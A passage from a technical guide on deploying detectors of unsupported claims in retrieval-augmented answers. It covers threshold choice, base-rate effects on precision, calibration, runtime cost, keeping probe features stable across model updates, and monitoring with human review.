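| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.603 | 0.513 | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| SelfCheckGPT (checks for contradictions between answers) | 0.606 | 0.713 | 0.679 | 0.700 |
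| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.734 | 0.764 |

SAPLMA had the advantage of training on labelled RAGTruth answers. But disagreement between samples is also an indirect sign of missing support, because a generator can repeat the same unsupported claim in every sample. If it made the same error about the ultrasound passage in all five samples, a sampling-based detector would miss it.

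## Setting the threshold and running the detector

An application uses the detector's score to decide whether to show an answer, hold it back or send it to a person. The best threshold depends on how common unsupported claims are and how serious each kind of mistake is, so a developer can't simply copy one from a paper.

### From sentence flags to a decision about the answer

A detector that scores sentences needs a rule for judging the whole answer. InterpDetect flags an answer if it flags any sentence in it. This matches the definition of an unsupported answer, but each sentence adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, the probability that all five sentences of a supported answer pass is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The rule would therefore wrongly flag about 41% of these answers.

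| Sentences in the answer | Supported answers flagged | Sentence false-alarm rate that would flag only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 57% | 1.3% |

Errors within one answer probably tend to occur together, because its sentences share a source and a style. If so, the real rate lies between 10% and the figure in the table.

InterpDetect's sentence classifier wrongly flagged about 15% of supported validation sentences, and its training answers averaged 4.2 sentences. If errors were independent, flagging an answer whenever any of its sentences is flagged would wrongly flag nearly half of supported four-sentence answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that mislabelled training sentences explain why the detector's recall is higher than its precision, but this rule could produce the same pattern even if every label were correct.

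The simplest remedy is to raise the sentence threshold. The detector flags an answer when its highest sentence score reaches the threshold, so a developer can choose the threshold by using these highest scores from labelled whole answers, without assuming that errors are independent. With a higher threshold, the detector will miss more unsupported sentences, and long answers will still trigger more false alarms than short ones.

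Averaging the sentence scores also reduces false alarms, but it can hide a single error. If one sentence scores 0.9 and four score 0.1, the average is 0.26. Averaging may still do well in tests because people who label whole summaries seem to do something similar. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge each sentence of summaries that people had labelled as a whole. On two of four benchmarks, for all five models, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with the strict rule. Results on the other two were mixed. RAGTruth largely avoids this problem because its annotators marked individual words.

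A detector can also classify the whole answer, as Rathmayr and colleagues do, which gives one score and one false-alarm rate. For long answers, max pooling may work better than their averaging. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), max pooling had the highest AUROC in all six tests on long factual answers, though those tests had no source text. An application can use the whole-answer score to decide whether to flag an answer and the sentence scores to show a reviewer where to look.

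### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at two base rates.

| | 35% unsupported | 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers caught | 280 of 350 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 65 of 650 | 95 of 950 |
| Precision | 81% | 30% |

The detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate in both columns, but at the lower base rate most of its flags are wrong. To reach 81% precision there with the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1%. RAGTruth's test set has a base rate of 35%, but an application with a good generator may have a base rate much closer to the one in the second column.

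With the 14B reader and a threshold of 0.5, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe has an F1 of 0.763 on the whole test set but about 0.40 on the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly 10% of which are unsupported. The lower base rate probably explains most of the drop. If the probe's precision and recall were both 0.763 overall, and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, F1 would fall to about 0.52 at a base rate of 10%. The rest of the drop is presumably because the probe is less accurate on those two models' answers.

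*HalluScan* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Thresholds chosen to maximise F1 in subjects with high hallucination rates, such as science (93%), had an F1 of 0.06 on commonsense questions, where the rate was 2.5%, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer.

### Choosing the threshold

If the scores are reliable probabilities, the threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability of an unsupported claim exceeds:

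cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/11, or about 0.09, if a miss is ten times as bad.

A developer can also choose the threshold directly on validation answers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They minimised a weighted sum of the error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts. The validation answers need the same base rate as the application if the target is precision or F1, but not if it is recall or the false-alarm rate.

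*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) gives a method for setting the threshold to meet a recall target, using only unsupported examples that the classifier hasn't trained on. With 99 such examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new unsupported answer then has at most a 10% chance of scoring lower, provided it comes from the same population as the examples. For n examples, the threshold's position, counting up from the lowest score, is (n + 1) × the acceptable miss rate. The paper rounds fractions up, but they must be rounded down for the guarantee to hold. The method doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak detector might have to flag nearly everything to reach the target.

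An application can also use two thresholds, passing answers below the lower one, flagging answers above the upper one and sending the rest to a more expensive model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

Rathmayr and colleagues had less success with a similar design, in which the probe rescored only the answers for which LettuceDetect's score was uncertain. AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect alone, but the best achievable F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042. The two detectors' scores were on different scales, so no single threshold suited both. This problem did not arise with Gemini Flash, which returned a verdict instead of a score. A developer who chains two scoring detectors should give each its own threshold.

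### Checking and correcting the probabilities

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are unsupported, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are unsupported. To check this, a developer sorts labelled answers into groups by score, often ten, and compares each group's average score with its share of unsupported answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 answers have an average score of 0.2 and 30 of them are unsupported, while another 100 have an average score of 0.8 and 70 are unsupported. Both gaps are 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.10.

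Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had calibration errors of 0.073 to 0.088 on the whole test set, but up to 0.121 on a single task. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out across tasks. Suppose a detector scores every answer 0.4, and 60% of the answers are unsupported on one task and 20% on another. It looks perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two tasks but is off by 0.2 on each.

A change in base rate also makes scores misleading. Rathmayr and colleagues gave supported and unsupported answers equal total weight in training, so in theory their probe's scores correspond to a base rate of 50%. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is unsupported. If only 10% of an application's answers are unsupported, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and the corrected odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. This correction is valid only if only the base rate has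 changed.

There are three common ways to recalibrate scores using labelled validation answers:

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and 0.5 doesn't change.
- Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the score, so it can also correct scores that are too high or too low overall.
- Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. It is the most flexible of the three and the easiest to overfit.

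In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error on 484 held-out items from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088. Platt scaling is a sensible default with a few hundred answers. None of these methods makes a detector better at ranking answers, because they don't reverse the order of any two scores.

Singh and colleagues applied temperature scaling with a constant of 2, then isotonic regression. The first step should have made almost no difference, because an isotonic fit depends on the order of the scores and temperature scaling preserves that order. They fitted one isotonic curve to HaluEval alone for questions, another to two claim-checking datasets for single claims, and a third for everything else. They kept RAGTruth out of the question curve because its scores were distributed so differently from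 HaluEval's that mixing the two made the results worse.

With separate curves, the application must decide which one to use for each new input. If it used the question curve for a customer's question about a contract, the scores for natural answers would probably be too close to 0 or 1, because that curve was fitted to HaluEval's planted errors, which the detector separated almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues know which dataset each test example came from, but inputs to a deployed detector have no such label. They don't report calibration errors, so the benefit of the three curves is unclear. For an application with one kind of input, a single Platt fit on its own answers is simpler and probably safer.

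### Speed and cost

The smallest reader model in the table below has by far the slowest detector. The times are averages per answer.

| Detector | GPU | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Qwen2.5 3B | A100 | 60 ms |
| Linear probe, Qwen2.5 7B | A100 | 119 ms |
| Linear probe, Llama 3.1 8B | A100 | 120 ms |
| Linear probe, Qwen2.5 14B | A100 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | A100 | 81 ms |
| InterpDetect features, Qwen3-0.6B | L4 | 42 seconds |

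To check 100,000 answers a day, the 3B probe would need under two hours on one A100, while InterpDetect would need about 49 L4s running continuously. An A100 is several times faster than an L4, but that accounts for only a small part of the 700-fold difference in GPU time.

A linear probe needs one forward pass and a weighted sum. InterpDetect also needs the attention weights of all 448 heads and a separate encoder to compare passages. To compute its knowledge scores, it converts hidden states to next-word probabilities twice for each of 28 feed-forward layers, or 56 times per token, while a normal forward pass does this once. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, each conversion takes about 156 million multiplications. All 56 take nearly 9 billion, roughly 15 times as many as the forward pass.

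Even so, an L4 should do this arithmetic in about a second or less for an answer of ordinary length. Most of the 42 seconds therefore probably comes from inefficient code, such as processing heads and layers one at a time or encoding the same passage repeatedly. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping only the scores from later layers, which would reduce the number of conversions.

The probe's running time depends on input length. On RAGTruth's test answers, the 3B probe was faster than LettuceDetect-large. On a larger set that included many shorter HaluEval inputs, it was slower (49 ms versus 37 ms).

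A probe on the generator's own activations can take even less compute, because the generator has already produced them. In Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet measurements, SAPLMA's classifier took less than a millisecond per answer once the hidden states were available. SAPLMA took about 5 seconds per 100 examples, while most detectors that needed five extra answers took 430 to 450 seconds. Using a separate reader model adds the compute for its forward pass.

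### What must stay the same after training

The classifier's weights apply only to features computed in the same way as in training. The developer should save these settings with the classifier and change none of them without retesting:

- the exact version of the reader model
- the layer and the pooling method
- the prompt template, including spaces and the way the program splits the text into tokens
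- the numerical precision
- the means, standard deviations and any PCA directions from the training data

The evidence is mixed on how much a change in numerical precision harms a probe. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally mixed precisions and lost 0.02 to 0.16 in AUROC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compressed two models to lower precision without retraining the probes, which detected things like harmful requests and private data. The median change in AUROC was only −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the compression method. Rathmayr and colleagues don't say which precisions they mixed or which version of their probe was affected. Their larger losses might be explained by an overfitted probe with very large weights, which would magnify small changes in the hidden states.

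A probe can still work when the reader runs at low numerical precision. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports AUROCs of at least 0.904 for probes trained and tested on 4-bit models, although the benchmarks supplied the correct and incorrect answers. A developer who wants to save memory can therefore compress the reader before extracting the training features.

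Fine-tuning the reader is riskier. In Duan's experiments, it lowered the median AUROC by 0.037 to 0.057. Even when AUROC hardly changes, the same threshold can produce a very different false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with another public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

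A separate reader avoids this problem as long as its developer keeps using the same version. If the developer has to change the reader, they should extract the features again and retrain the classifier. For a minor update, it may be enough to rescore stored supported answers and reset the threshold to restore the old false-alarm rate. Resetting the threshold this way with harmless prompts brought false-alarm rates back to target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study. The stored set should also include unsupported answers, because changes in recall can't be measured without them.

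### What to monitor

The flag rate is the easiest thing to track, but it isn't the base rate. In the earlier example with 5% of answers unsupported, the detector flags 135 of 1,000 answers, or 13.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction:

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), which gives the correct 5%. But if the developer had measured the false-alarm rate as 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would be only 2.2%. The correction is even less stable for a weak detector, whose recall and false-alarm rate are close together.

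A sudden change in the flag rate is a useful warning. The generator may have become worse, users may be asking different questions, or a software update may have changed the features. A steady rate is less informative, because the detector can miss new kinds of error. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge in a production system reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23.

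The developer should also track source and answer lengths, because some features reverse direction on longer sources and the any-sentence rule flags longer answers more often. Inputs longer than any in the training data should go to a person or another detector until the developer has tested this detector on them.

Only human checks can show whether the detector still works, and they must include answers that it didn't flag. In the 5% example, the 865 unflagged answers contain only ten unsupported ones, so checking 100 of them at random would find about one. Checking a larger share of the answers just below the threshold is more efficient, as long as the estimates correct for the uneven sampling. If reviewers check one in five of those answers and one in 50 of the rest, each error in the first group should count as five errors and each error in the second as 50.

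Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many checked answers. To measure a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, reviewers would need to check about 1,100 supported answers. A small application could collect that many over several months, provided the reader, the generator and the kind of source stay the same. The checked answers can also go into the next training set, but the developer should keep some, grouped by source, for testing only.
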